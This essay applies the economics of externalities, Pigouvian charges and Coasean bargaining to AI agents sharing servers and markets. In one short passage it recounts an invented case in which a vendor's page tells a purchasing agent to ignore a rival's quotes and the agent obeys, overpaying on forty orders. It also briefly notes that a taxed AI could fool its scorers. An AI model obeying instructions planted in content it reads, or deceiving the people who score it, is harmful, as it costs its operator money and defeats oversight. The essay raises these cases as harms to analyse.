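# Pricing the harms that autonomous AI agents impose on one another

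## How one agent's actions cost another

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal on someone's behalf and chooses its own steps. People and firms use agents to write code, compare prices, place orders and book travel. The person or firm an agent acts for is its operator, who gains or loses from what the agent does. Agents with different operators increasingly share the same servers, websites and markets, where one can slow another down, feed it false information or crowd it out, usually without its operator being charged for the harm. Economists have studied this kind of uncompensated harm for about a century, mostly between factories and their neighbours, and have devised several ways to make people take account of the harm they do to others. How well those methods work for software agents is a newer question.

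An externality is a cost or benefit that an action brings to someone who neither pays nor receives anything for it. The economist Arthur Pigou described the problem in 1920 without using the word. His examples included industrial smoke, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) recounts. The price of a factory's goods reflects the coal and labour the owner pays for, but not the dirt the neighbours live with. CORE Econ's *Air pollution* traces such gaps to missing rights and contracts. For example, a bystander cannot sue a smoker over second-hand smoke. The same gap arises all the time among AI agents, because no contract ties an agent's operator to the strangers whose requests are waiting behind the agent's at a server.

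### Congestion, spam and corrupted information

Congestion is the easiest of these harms to picture. GitHub (2026), which stores code for software developers, attributes its rapid traffic growth largely to AI-assisted and agentic work. Developers and their tools made about 1.4 billion commits (saved changes to code) there in April 2026 and were making 2.9 billion a month by late summer, according to *GitHub CTO Promises Overhaul after Outages*. GitHub explained in April that, at its scale, queues grow and programs that get no answer try again, which adds more traffic.

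On August 17, GitHub broke down for more than seven hours. GitHub (2026) attributed the outage to a new traffic peak, which overloaded the machines that spread requests across servers in one data centre, and to a bug that made client programs retry too much. Bishop (2026), in *GitHub outage disrupts developers worldwide in latest setback for Microsoft coding platform*, linked the outage to AI coding tools whose use had grown beyond what the company had planned capacity for. That is plausible given the growth figures, but GitHub did not identify agents as the source of that day's peak in its account.

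Spam uses up attention instead of server time. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues give the example of AI-written job applications that flood employers. Each applicant gains a little from applying more widely, but employers have to spend time reading all the applications.

For corrupted information, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, work through an invented case. A factory's purchasing agent reads a vendor's catalogue page, and the page contains a line instructing any reader to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys. It places forty orders at 20 per cent above the market price before the monthly review. (A clerk who misread the page would probably have made one bad order.)

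### Losses that only move money

Some losses that one agent causes another are no reason to charge anyone. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) imagines two personal assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. Suppose they act for Ann and Ben, and the room is listed at 80 but is worth 100 to Ann and 110 to Ben. Without Ben, Ann's agent would have booked it for 80, leaving her 20 better off. Instead, Ben's agent bids the price up to 100, Ann's agent drops out, and she loses that 20.

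But the hotel now collects 100 instead of 80, so it gains what Ann lost. Ben gets a room worth 10 more to him than he paid. Economists measure the combined effect by welfare, the sum of all parties' payoffs, in which payments between them cancel out. The room adds 110 to welfare when Ben gets it and would have added 100 if Ann had, so the outbidding raised welfare by 10.

Ann's loss is a pecuniary externality, meaning that it reaches her only through the market price. If a regulator charged Ben's agent 20 for it, the agent could bid no more than 90 without losing money, so Ann would get the room and welfare would be 10 lower. Congestion is different because nobody gains the time that a waiting agent loses. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) calls effects like this, which change what other people can consume or produce, technical externalities, and puts most externalities in that category.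 They are also called real externalities.

The distinction is easier to draw for a hotel room than in other cases. In the purchasing case, much of the factory's overpayment is a transfer to the dishonest vendor. The real losses are the orders that went to a worse supplier and the effort that every buyer must now spend checking catalogue pages. Darapaneni and colleagues count a rival's lost revenue among the external effects of an agent's order. If the agent had chosen the cheaper vendor honestly, that loss would be pecuniary and should not be charged for. They also count the risk to workers when the goods are safety-critical, which is a real harm even if the agent chose honestly.

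Faivre and Cen treat rising electricity bills near data centres as an externality. They mention a $27 increase that the utility AEP Ohio told households to expect in June 2025, partly because of data-centre demand. They also point to grid upgrades that taxpayers fund, and to idle capacity whose cost utilities may spread over other customers. Both use up resources for one party at another's expense, so at least part of the bill is a "real" externality. Any increase that comes only from more people wanting electricity looks pecuniary.

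The rule that pecuniary losses cancel depends on markets working well. Where traders are short of cash or cannot insure themselves, a fall in price can force sales that do lasting damage. Ordinary outbidding is very different from this, but Tomašev and colleagues worry about a similar case, in which a crash among trading agents, like the 2010 "flash crash" where automated trading set off a sudden market collapse, spills into the wider economy.

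### Whose interest a self-interested agent serves

"Self-interested" is a slightly odd word for a deployed agent. Shahidi and colleagues note that AI agents, unlike human ones, get no satisfaction from being paid. Darapaneni and colleagues go further, arguing that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, so incentive pay, the usual remedy for a wayward manager, cannot influence it. *How to Count AIs*, a 2026 paper on legal liability, takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that agents already pursue goals and can therefore respond to incentives.

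Much of this disagreement goes away if "self-interested" describes what an agent optimizes and makes no claim about what it wants. A self-interested agent pursues its operator's goal and gives no weight to other people's losses unless that goal or some rule includes them. The operator may have to pay for those losses. In February 2024 a tribunal ruled against a company in a dispute over its AI system, and *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (2025) cites the case to show the liabilities firms may take on when they hand tasks to agents.

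A charge can change an agent's behaviour in two ways. The operator may notice the bill and change the agent's instructions, or the agent may weigh the charge itself because its goal includes saving the operator's money. The first way is enough for simple programs. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes trading bots that rigidly execute a firm's strategy as really a society of firms, since people made all the choices beforehand. But an agent that decides for itself how many requests to send, with nobody watching, has to weigh the charge itself, or its behaviour will change only after the operator reads the invoice.

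### The shared queue

A small example makes it possible to compute how much damage self-interest does. Several agents send requests to one server. Agent *i* sends *x_i* requests, and *X* is the total that everyone sends. An answer with no delay at all would be worth 12 to the operator, and every request in the queue, the agent's own included, takes 1 off the value of every answer. Each request therefore earns 12 − *X*, and agent *i* earns

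*x_i*(12 − *X*).

If one of two agents sends 4 requests, the other earns *x*(8 − *x*) for sending *x* requests, which is 15 for three, 16 for four and 15 for five. Its best choice is therefore four. The first agent has the same payoffs, so when both send four, neither can earn more by changing only its own number. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium.

The general method is to find where an agent's earnings stop rising as it sends more requests. The first agent earns *x₁*(12 − *x₁* − *x₂*), which has slope 12 − 2*x₁* − *x₂* with respect to *x₁*. The slope is zero when *x₁* = (12 − *x₂*)/2. By symmetry, both agents send the same number *x*, so *x* = (12 − *x*)/2, which gives *x* = 4. The total is 8 requests, so each request earns 12 − 8 = 4, each agent earns 16, and welfare is 32.

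Each agent would earn 18 instead of 16 if both made 3 requests. Together they earn *X*(12 − *X*), which is highest at a total of 6 requests, where it equals 36, compared with 35 at 5 or 7.

Left alone, they won't stay there:

| Requests by A and B | A earns | B earns | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| 4 and 3 | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| 3 and 4 | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| 4 and 4 | 16 | 16 | 32 |

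If B sends 3, A earns more by sending 4 (20 against 18). If B sends 4, A again earns more by sending 4 (16 against 15). The same is true for B, so both send 4 and earn 16 each, although they would earn 18 each if both sent 3. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by an action that leaves all of them worse off when all take it. It can happen without malice or mistakes, and smarter agents would reach the same outcome faster.

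Each agent ignores the losses that its requests impose on the others. When B sends 4, A's fourth request raises A's own earnings by 1 and lowers B's by 4, from 20 to 16. Marginal damage is the extra loss to everyone else from one more unit of an agent's activity. Here it equals the number of requests that the others have in the queue, *X* − *x_i*, because each of those requests earns 1 less. One more request does 4 of damage when both agents send 4 and 3 when both send 3, so anyone setting a price on requests has to choose between those figures.

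With five agents, the slope condition becomes 12 − 2*x* − 4*x* = 0, because each agent shares the server with four others that each send *x*. That gives *x* = 2 and a total of 10. Each request earns only 2, each agent earns 4, and welfare falls to 20. The best total is still 6, which would earn 36, because the server hasn't changed. With *n* agents, the same method gives 12/(*n* + 1) requests per agent.

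| Agents | Requests each | Total *X* | Earned per request | Welfare | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 36 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 | 36 |

A lone agent gets the full 36 without any outside rule because it bears all the delay it causes. As other operators' agents join the queue, each agent bears a smaller share of the delay it causes. With five agents, an agent that sends a second request gains 1, while the other four lose a total of 8.

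The straight-line delay is a simplification that probably understates the harm. On a real server, retries can make delay grow much faster than traffic once the queue is long, as GitHub found in August, so the last few requests may do far more damage than the formula predicts.

The example also leaves out everyone who has no agent in the queue. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which models agents that use people's online accounts for them, lists privacy leakage, fraud risk, system load and security holes among the harms that may affect the platform or third parties. Unlike another agent's operator, a worker exposed to faulty safety equipment has no account to pay compensation into and no software that could negotiate or complain, and may never learn that an agent placed the order.

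If each request also does 2 units of harm to outsiders, welfare is *X*(12 − *X*) − 2*X*, and the best total drops from 6 requests to 5, where welfare is 25. Two agents that agreed to maximize their combined earnings would still send 6, earning 36 between them but doing 12 units of harm to outsiders, for a welfare of 24. The gap is small with these numbers, but it grows with the harm to outsiders, and no deal between the two agents alone will close it.

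### Four remedies and where they part

One remedy is a Pigouvian charge, a fee on each request equal to its marginal damage at the best joint outcome. Another is Coasean bargaining, named after the economist Ronald Coase, in which somebody assigns rights to the server and the agents negotiate privately over who uses it. A designer can instead build other agents' losses into each agent's objective, so that it holds back without any payment. A server's owner can also cap requests in advance, or the law can hold operators liable for the damage afterwards.

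All four remedies would bring the two-agent queue to a total of 6 if everyone knew the numbers and every agent responded as the formulas assume. People who favour different remedies mostly disagree about which of those assumptions will fail. They disagree about whether anyone can measure the damage an agent does when the delay has many causes and the victims are scattered, and whether an agent built on a language model will send fewer requests because they cost more. They also disagree about whether agents that can make deals will find the good ones, or will haggle, bluff and break their word. Some evidence comes from blockchain bots and web crawlers, which have already faced fees for what they do.

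## Charge each agent for the damage it does

The oldest answer to problems like the shared queue is to charge for each request, at a price high enough that the operator pays for the delay that request causes. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou compared what an extra unit of resources earns for the person who invests it (the private net product) with what it adds for everyone (the social net product). Investors care only about the private product, so their self-interest puts resources to good use when the two are equal, but not when part of the effect falls on somebody else. In that case, the state may be able to raise total income by intervening.

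Pigou's cases include a landowner whose game rabbits overrun the farm next door, a factory that spoils a residential area, and motor cars that wear out the roads. In cases like these, A serves B for money and C suffers. Changing the contract between A and B doesn't help C, so Pigou looked to the state's "bounties and taxes". He made an exception for the rabbits where one neighbour rents from the other, because the rent can then make up for the damage. Britain already taxed petrol and motor cars and spent the money on roads, which Pigou considered a very incomplete use of the principle.

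Pigou was equally firm that some losses should not be charged for. Some town councils held back electric lighting to protect their gas works, and some writers thought that anyone building new plant should count the old plant's losses as a cost. Pigou answered that customers gain whatever the old producers lose through lower prices. The producers' loss is a pecuniary externality, so a Pigouvian charge would not apply to it.

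### Finding the right fee

Suppose the server's owner charges *t* for each request. Agent *i* then keeps

*x_i*(12 − *X*) − *t x_i*.

With two agents, the first agent's earnings have slope 12 − 2*x₁* − *x₂* − *t*. If both agents send *x* requests, this slope is zero when *x* = (12 − *t*)/3. The best total is 6 requests, or 3 from each agent, which requires *t* = 3.

This is easy to check. If B sends 3, A keeps 8 by sending two requests, 9 by sending three and 8 by sending four. Before the fee, a fourth request raised A's earnings from 18 to 20, but a gain of 2 is not worth a fee of 3. B faces the same numbers, so both send 3 and welfare is back at 36. (The fee is a transfer from the agents to the server's owner, so it cancels out.)

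The fee is 3 because one more request from A slows down three of B's. An agent that pays its marginal damage, *X* − *x_i*, gains from sending another request only when the group gains too. When *n* agents share the best total of 6 equally, each sends 6/*n*, so the fee is 6 − 6/*n*. With five agents, the fee is 4.8 and each sends 1.2 requests (six every five minutes if the queue clears once a minute), which raises welfare from 20 to 36. A lone agent should pay nothing because it delays nobody else.

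A fee equal to the damage agents do before they are charged is too high, because the fee shortens the queue and each request then does less damage. Two uncharged agents do 4 of damage per request. A fee of 4 cuts them to 2⅔ requests each and leaves welfare at 35.6, only slightly below 36. Five uncharged agents do 8 of damage per request, and a fee of 8 cuts their total from 10 requests to 3⅓. Welfare is then 28.9, which is better than the 20 they had without a fee but far short of 36.

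A platform that doesn't know the formula can still find the right charge by trial and error. With five agents, it charges 8, waits for their behavior to settle, measures the damage again and finds 2.7. It then charges 2.7, and keeps setting each new charge to the latest measured damage. The next measurements are 6.2, 3.9 and 5.4, which gradually approach 4.8. This only works if the platform can measure the damage, which is itself difficult.

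The same method covers harm to people who have no agent in the queue. When each request also did 2 units of harm to outsiders, the best total for two agents was 5 requests. The right fee is then 4.5 per request, with 2.5 for the delay to the other agent and 2 for the harm to outsiders, and it brings welfare to 25.

### Giving the money back

A fee of 3 would leave operators worse off. Without it, each of the two agents earns 16. With it, each earns 18 from its requests but pays 9 in fees, so it keeps only 9. Whoever collects the fees gets the entire gain of 2 per agent, plus 7 that each agent would otherwise have kept.

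The collector can give it back. If each operator gets a fixed 9, it ends up with 18 and is better off than before the fee. The refund leaves behaviour alone because an agent receives the same 9 whether it sends three requests or four, so the fourth still costs 3. Other ways of returning the money weaken the fee or cancel it:

| What happens to the fee of 3 | Real cost of one more request | Requests each | Welfare |
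|---|---|---|---|
| Collector keeps it, or pays a fixed sum to each | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| Both agents share the total equally | 1.5 | 3.5 | 35 |
| Each gets a share in proportion to its requests | 0 | 4 | 32 |

When two agents split the fees equally, each gets half of its own fee back, so it effectively pays only half. With a thousand agents, each would get back a thousandth of its own fee, which is negligible. A bigger problem with many agents is that a fixed refund per agent rewards operators for registering more agents, so the refund should go to each verified operator instead.

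The collector doesn't have to return the money to the agents. It could buy more servers, much as Britain spent its petrol duty on roads, or compensate outsiders for their losses. Faivre and Cen point out that tax revenue need not reach the people harmed unless the law reserves it for them. They also see a drawback to reserving it, because needs change and reserved money can't be redirected to meet new ones.

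### Why software agents look suitable

An agent's request can delay many agents it has never dealt with. A posted fee can cover all of these delays, and each agent only has to read one number. Arranging a separate payment within every pair would be impractical, since five agents form 10 pairs and a thousand form 499,500. When there are many small agents, the fee is also nearly the same for each of them, and in the queue it approaches 6.

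A price can also pick out which requests are worth sending. Suppose five operators have one request each, worth 14, 12, 10, 8 and 6 before delay, and each request in the queue still takes 1 off every answer. All five send, because even the last one earns 6 − 5 = 1. Welfare is 25. A fee of 3, which is what the fourth request costs the other three, keeps only the least valuable request away, and welfare rises to 28. Nobody had to ask the operators what their requests were worth. (A limit of four requests would do equally well if the right four got in.)

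*Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (2026) applies almost the same calculation to classification jobs that share a set of language models. It adds a "congestion price" to the ordinary cost of each query, and this price includes the cost of the extra waiting that the query causes other jobs. Given those prices, each type of job can choose its cheapest route without looking at what the others do. The prices help to route jobs, and rival firms need not pay them to one another, so the paper is better evidence that such charges can be calculated than that rival firms would accept them.

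Metering is less of an obstacle for agents than it was for smoke, because a platform that sells access to its servers usually knows which account sent each request and already bills that account. Darapaneni and colleagues stress that holding an actor liable for a harm requires tracing the harm to that actor, so a record linking decisions to actions has to come first. Charging an agent for harm requires the same kind of record. A server log is enough for congestion, but it would not show which of forty purchasing agents first accepted a poisoned catalogue page as true.

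Very small payments are also becoming practical. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for agents that trade over blockchains, describes an agent paying $0.001 for one answer from a model and $0.00001 for one database record. It predicts that newer blockchain systems will handle such payments for "fractions of a cent". But even a fee of a tenth of a cent would be a hundred times the price of the database record, so the scheme depends on bundling many payments into one, which the paper also proposes. A blockchain seems unnecessary for a platform that bills its customers every month.

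The unit on which the fee is charged matters, though, because an agent can't properly weigh a bill it can't foresee. An agent can count its requests before it sends them, but its use of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, is harder to predict. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study of eight leading models on 500 coding tasks, in which token use varied by up to a factor of 30 between runs of the same task. The models' forecasts of their own token use were too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39.

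### Charges that people have proposed

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the most direct proposal for agents. They want a controlled agent market in which people pay if their agents use a disproportionate share of computing power, pollute shared information or add to the risk of a general breakdown.

Tomašev and colleagues work through the example of a shared database that agents search before answering. An agent that fills it with near-duplicates makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate. The database would compare each new entry with its existing entries and immediately set a fee, high for an entry that is 95 per cent redundant and low for one that is new and verifiable. The researchers admit that redundancy is sometimes harmless or even useful, and that other settings would need their own ways of estimating the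 value of information.

They also suggest micro-taxes on interactions between agents, modelled on Tobin taxes, small taxes on financial transactions meant to calm rapid trading. When an action costs almost nothing, an agent can haggle by making offer after offer, ask a server the same question every second or keep probing another agent for weaknesses. A tiny tax on each interaction would make this behaviour expensive in bulk. They say such taxes have risks and downsides but don't list them.

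A tax on every interaction is only loosely a Pigouvian charge. It suits the shared queue, where each request does the same damage, but it would also tax an agent that warns another about a fraud. It would tax a job ten times if it passed between ten specialised agents and perhaps once if a single large agent did it all, which gives operators a reason to build the large one. The database fee is better because it rises with the harm.

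*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) simulates an agent economy with both kinds of charge. One is a tax on the payment in each interaction, split between the two parties. The other makes each party bear a set share of the expected harm, from none to all of it. The paper calls the tax Pigouvian, but the second charge is closer to Pigou's idea.

Charging both parties for all the harm a deal does to outsiders can block deals that would add to welfare. If a deal is worth 5 to each party and does 6 of harm to outsiders, it adds 4 to welfare. Both parties would refuse it if each had to pay 6, so they should pay 6 between them.

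Most proposals for taxing AI address more than the damage agents do to one another. In their survey, Faivre and Cen separate three purposes: correcting harmful behaviour, sharing out AI's gains and costs, and paying for regulators. Only the first requires a rate close to the marginal damage, and it also requires a tax on something the payer can cut back. They consider taxes on tokens, on purchases of computing power and on the electricity and water that data centres use, and find a gap in each. For example, a tax on tokens or on calls to a provider's model misses much of model training and may encourage firms to run their own models.

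A token tax would mostly fail to charge agents for the delays they cause in the shared queue. An agent can spend a million tokens thinking on its operator's own computer without delaying anyone, or it can delay others by sending a thousand short requests that use hardly any tokens.

Faivre and Cen also doubt that every harm should have a price. A congestion fee works as intended when a firm pays it and carries on with a request that is worth the fee. But a fee for discriminating against job applicants fails if the firm pays and keeps discriminating, and it may even look like permission. They put privacy loss in the same category as discrimination. This seems right, and it means that a Pigouvian scheme for agents needs a list of things agents may not do at any price.

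### Developer, operator or the AI itself

In the queue example, the operator should pay the fee, since the operator's instructions decide how many requests the agent sends. Charging the model's developer could work as well if the developer passed the fee on to operators at 3 per request. If the developer raised its monthly subscription price instead, an operator's fourth request would cost nothing extra and the queue would stay as long as before.

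Faivre and Cen point out that a corrective tax can work by being passed on in higher prices, which reduce the harmful activity. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on tokens, warns that the same price rise could push out the users with the least money. A fixed refund would help them, at least if they are customers the collector can identify.

For some harms, it is better to charge the developer than the agent. If thousands of agents retry too fast because of a fault in the model they share, the developer can fix it once for all of them. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer who decides how far to go beyond existing technology without knowing what harm will follow.

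Charging a developer for actual harm after it occurs fails when the law limits the developer's losses, because the developer ignores any damage beyond that limit. Charging for expected harm in advance avoids this problem. But when the regulator and the developer disagree about the danger, the regulator needs to know what the developer really believes, and the developer has a reason to feign pessimism. The paper concludes that such taxes are too complex to use in practice and turns to testing and regulatory approval.

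This argument is strong for rare, enormous harms but much weaker for a queue, where each request does a little damage and the agent can be charged for it within seconds.

In *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues (2025) propose taxing AI systems themselves when neither the programmers nor the owner can dictate, replicate or predict their behaviour. They count ChatGPT among these systems. The law would treat each system as a person for tax purposes, as it does a company, and tax its income at a rate that rises with its score on a harm index. The owner would first assess the system, for instance on how often it invents facts, and the tax authority would audit the assessment. Countries where the system's users live would collect the tax, because the programmers, the owner and the servers may each be somewhere else.

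Avi-Yonah and colleagues would not simply tax the owner, because AI brings in only a small part of the income of a company like Google and an ordinary corporate tax would tax the rest too. They also think lawsuits are too slow and expensive for most victims, citing the roughly decade-long case that authors brought against Google over scanned books.

Avi-Yonah described a more literal version to Michigan Law. The AI would have its own bank account and an instruction to maximize the balance by all lawful means, so it would avoid harm to keep its tax rate down. His greatest worry was who would set the scores, and he preferred an outside agency to the tax authority. Making an agent care about money so that a tax can restrain it is also a little alarming, because the agent then has as much reason to fool the scorers as to behave well.

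In the shared queue, whether a tax changes the agents' behaviour depends on the score used to set its rate. A fixed tax of 30 per cent of earnings changes nothing, because the choice that earns the most before tax also earns the most after it, and both agents still send 4 requests. Suppose instead that the rate rises by one ninth of earnings for each request. If B sends 3, A keeps 10.9 from two requests, 12 from three and 11.1 from four, so A does best by sending three, as it does under the fee. This works only if the score responds to single requests, which a yearly rating of a whole model would not do.

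The company structure creates another difficulty. Avi-Yonah and colleagues would make owners strictly liable for everything their AI does unless they put it in a separate company with no other assets, and they expect owners to do this. For large harms, this recreates the problem that Guerreiro and colleagues identify, since a company whose only asset is a program has little to lose. An income tax is weaker still in one respect, because an AI that does great damage but makes no profit owes no tax.

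### Who should collect it

The platform is the obvious choice to collect congestion charges because it can monitor the queue, change the fee from minute to minute and turn away agents that don't pay, as some website owners already do with crawlers. A state is slower, and Faivre and Cen warn that firms may move their computing to places with lower taxes. But a state can charge for harm to outsiders, which a platform has no reason to do. The state can also set the rate and have the platform collect the charge, as shops collect sales tax.

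A shared protocol, a set of technical rules that many platforms follow, could set the fee and send the money somewhere other than the platform. Tomašev and colleagues would tie the identity of every agent, including those created by other agents, to a verified legal owner and keep a tamper-proof record of what each agent does. They concede that powerful people or a group of agents could capture such a central system and use its controls for their own ends.

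One objection to letting a platform set the fee is that it will charge whatever earns it the most. In the shared queue, the total number of requests at a fee of *t* is *n*(12 − *t*)/(*n* + 1). Revenue is *t* times that total, and it peaks at a fee of 6 however many agents there are.

| Agents | Right fee | Platform's fee | Welfare, no fee | Welfare, right fee | Welfare, platform's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
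| 1 | 0 | 6 | 36 | 36 | 27 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 32 | 36 | 32 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 6 | 20 | 36 | 35 |
| 11 | 5.45 | 6 | 11 | 36 | 35.75 |

The platform's fee does harm when there is one agent, wastes exactly as much as having no fee when there are two, and is nearly perfect when there are eleven. The economist Frank Knight noticed something similar in a debate with Pigou about crowded roads. *The Knight–Pigou Debate Revisited* (Salant and Seegert, 2018) recounts Knight's argument that the private owner of a single congested road would choose the same toll that Pigou recommended, so the government need not interfere.

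Knight's result is reassuring for a platform with many small, similar customers, but less so when their requests differ in value. For the five operators whose requests were worth 14, 12, 10, 8 and 6, the right fee was 3. A platform collects the most, about 21, by charging just under 7, which drives away the request worth 8 as well as the one worth 6. Welfare is then 27, compared with 25 with no fee and 28 with a fee of 3.

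A platform that can also sell memberships has a reason to set the right fee per request. In the two-agent queue, it could charge 3 per request and 9 to join, and collect the entire 36 instead of the 24 it would get from a fee of 6 alone. The queue would then be the right length, but the operators would have nothing left. That is a success if only the total matters, but it may not be if the way the total is divided matters too.

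Competition does not reliably solve the problem either. Salant and Seegert find that when two or more owners set tolls on separate congested roads, they choose Pigou's tolls only in a special case. Rival platforms may have similar trouble, partly because a platform that raises its fee sends some of its agents to the others. The others' queues get longer, which makes them less attractive and lets the first platform keep more of its customers at the higher price. A regulator who leaves the fee to the market therefore has to consider more than the number of platforms.

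## Let the agents bargain

A Pigouvian charge needs somebody, usually a platform or a state, to work out the right price and collect it. Ronald Coase argued that the parties can sometimes solve the problem by bargaining instead. Suppose agent A's next request would earn it 1 and cost agent B 4. B can pay A 2 not to send it, which leaves both better off, and no outsider has to know what the request is worth.

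Coase came to this idea through a problem much like the shared queue. In the 1950s he studied how the US government handed out radio frequencies. One station's broadcast can interfere with another's, and he argued that stations would settle the interference themselves if they owned frequencies and could trade them. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, recounts that economists at the University of Chicago thought this was a mistake, and that Coase defended it to them one evening at a journal editor's home. George Stigler, one of the economists, later recalled that the vote went from twenty for Pigou and one for Coase to twenty-one for Coase. Nobody actually voted, but Coase thought the story captured the mood. The editor then urged him to write up the general argument.

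### Harm runs both ways

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) begins by arguing, against the usual economic account, that harm is reciprocal. A confectioner's machines disturb the doctor next door. Stopping the machines would spare the doctor but harm the confectioner, so the sensible aim is to avoid the more serious harm. The same is true in the shared queue, where A's requests delay B's and B's delay A's, so neither agent is obviously the polluter.

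Coase's main example is a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land. Adding a third steer to the herd destroys another 3 tons of crops a year, and crops sell for $1 a ton. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, the third steer costs him $3 in damages. If it doesn't, the farmer will pay him up to $3 to keep only two steers, so keeping the third means giving up $3. Either way, he keeps it only if it earns him more than $3 after his other costs. The liability rule therefore changes who pays whom without changing the size of the herd.

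A deal can also change what the victim does. Coase imagines a field that costs $10 to farm and yields a crop worth $12, of which the cattle destroy $3 worth. If the cattle-raiser has to pay for the damage, the farmer still makes $2 and keeps planting, even though planting loses the two of them $1 overall. The cattle-raiser can offer the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the field empty, and both gain.

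Agents could bargain in a similar way. Suppose that A and B earn 18 each from the shared queue, and that B could earn 10 by moving its work to another server. A would then have the first server to itself and earn 36, so together they would earn 46 instead of 36. Both gain if A pays B between 8 and 18 to move. A fee of 3 per request would also persuade B to move, because B would keep only 9 by staying. But if A had to compensate B for every delay, B would have no reason to move.

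### The theorem and its conditions

Stigler named this result the Coase theorem in a 1966 textbook. Medema finds dozens of versions, many of them inconsistent with one another, and offers one that holds as a matter of logic. It has two parts:

- If the parties are rational and transaction costs are zero, they will reach an efficient outcome no matter who holds the rights at the start. Transaction costs are the costs of finding the affected parties, agreeing terms and enforcing them.
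- They will reach the *same* efficient outcome whoever holds the rights, provided that an extra dollar is worth the same to every party and that nobody's offers are limited by wealth.

Lü (2025), in *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges*, traces a version of the second condition to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. Each party's payoff has to be the value of what it uses plus the money it holds, *v*(*Q*) + *m*. The shared queue meets this condition because its payoffs are sums of money, but an operator with a small budget may not meet it. Suppose a start-up has only 20 to spend on an urgent request that is worth 100 to it, and a large firm's request is worth 30. The start-up will keep the next place in the queue if it already owns it, but can't afford to buy the place from the large firm.

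Rights have to be clear before anyone can trade them. Coase says that there can be no market transactions without an initial assignment of rights. This is a practical problem for software, because B gains nothing by paying A to send fewer requests if A's operator can open a second account and send the rest from there.

The condition about transaction costs is the most demanding. Lü's formal version assumes that whenever two parties could both gain from an exchange, some exchange follows. Trading must eventually stop, because there are only finitely many ways to divide the goods and nobody trades back to something worse. But this assumes that the parties find a deal and don't spoil it by haggling, and experiments are needed to test whether AI agents manage that.

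Coase didn't consider the theorem his main point. Medema describes it as a useful fiction, which Coase used to show that Pigou's taxes are unnecessary in a world where bargaining costs nothing. In the real world, markets, firms and governments all cost something to run, and he spent about two-thirds of the article on how to choose between them. He had already accepted that large numbers of people and poor information could make negotiation too expensive and strengthen the case for regulation. If AI agents make negotiation much cheaper, the comparison could favor bargaining instead.

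### Bargaining over the queue

The shared queue shows what rights do and don't change. Suppose the owner of the queue can decide who sends requests.

| Who owns the queue | What the agents do | A earns | B earns | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A sends 6, or sells B access | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| B | B sends 6, or sells A access | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Neither, with no deal | Each sends 4 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
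| Neither, with an equal deal | Each sends 3 | 18 | 18 | 36 |

If A owns the queue, it can send all 6 requests itself, or let B send 3 and charge B the 18 those requests earn. Either way A ends up with 36, because B has nothing more to offer. If nobody owns the queue, each agent can get 16 without a deal, so a deal adds only 4 for them to share. An equal split gives each agent 18, though a tough negotiator might get nearly 20.

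All three arrangements are equally efficient, but an operator would care a great deal about which one the law or the platform chose.

Agents also have reasons to misbehave before they agree. Coase admits that a cattle-raiser might enlarge his herd so that the farmer pays him more to shrink it, but he calls such moves preliminaries that don't affect the final outcome. In the queue, suppose A convinces B that it will send 6 requests whatever happens. B's best reply is to send 3, which leaves A with 18 and B with 9. If they then strike a deal that adds 9 and split the gain equally, A gets 22.5 and B gets 13.5. The total is 36 again, as Coase says. But until they agree, total welfare is 27, below the 32 they had before they tried to bargain.

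A bare promise to send 3 requests each won't hold, either. If B keeps to 3, A does best by sending 4.5, which earns it 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25 instead of 18. Cheating therefore gains A at most 2.25, so a contract that penalizes cheating by more than that will hold.

Suppose whoever sends more than 3 requests must pay the other agent 2.5. If A cheats, it now earns at most 17.75, less than the 18 it gets by keeping the deal. The agents won't both keep cheating, either. If both send 4, their payments cancel and each earns 16, but A could get 17.5 by going back to 3, with 15 from its requests and 2.5 from B.

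This contract is easy to enforce if the platform counts requests and holds a deposit from each agent. Enforcement gets harder as the group grows. When five agents share the best total, one can gain up to 5.76 by cheating, and an agent that never signs can benefit from the shorter queue without giving anything up.

### Personal agents as negotiators

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier argues that AI could remove most of the transaction costs that have prevented such deals. (Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) Governments regulate noise, traffic and smoke partly because millions of people can't find one another, state their terms and enforce what they agree. Krier imagines everyone having a personal agent that knows their preferences in detail and can negotiate with millions of other agents within seconds.

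In one of his examples, a delivery truck's agent plans a route past the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent asks a high price for letting diesel fumes into the street, and the truck's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of a detour. Suppose forty households ask for 5 cents each, or $2 in total. The truck takes the detour if it costs $1.50, but pays the fee and drives through if the detour costs $3. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the other agents can waive the fee.

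The clean air fee looks a lot like a Pigouvian charge, except that the residents set it and keep the money. A regulator therefore doesn't have to guess how much each family minds the fumes. But residents who set a price together may overcharge, as a platform may when it sets its own fee.

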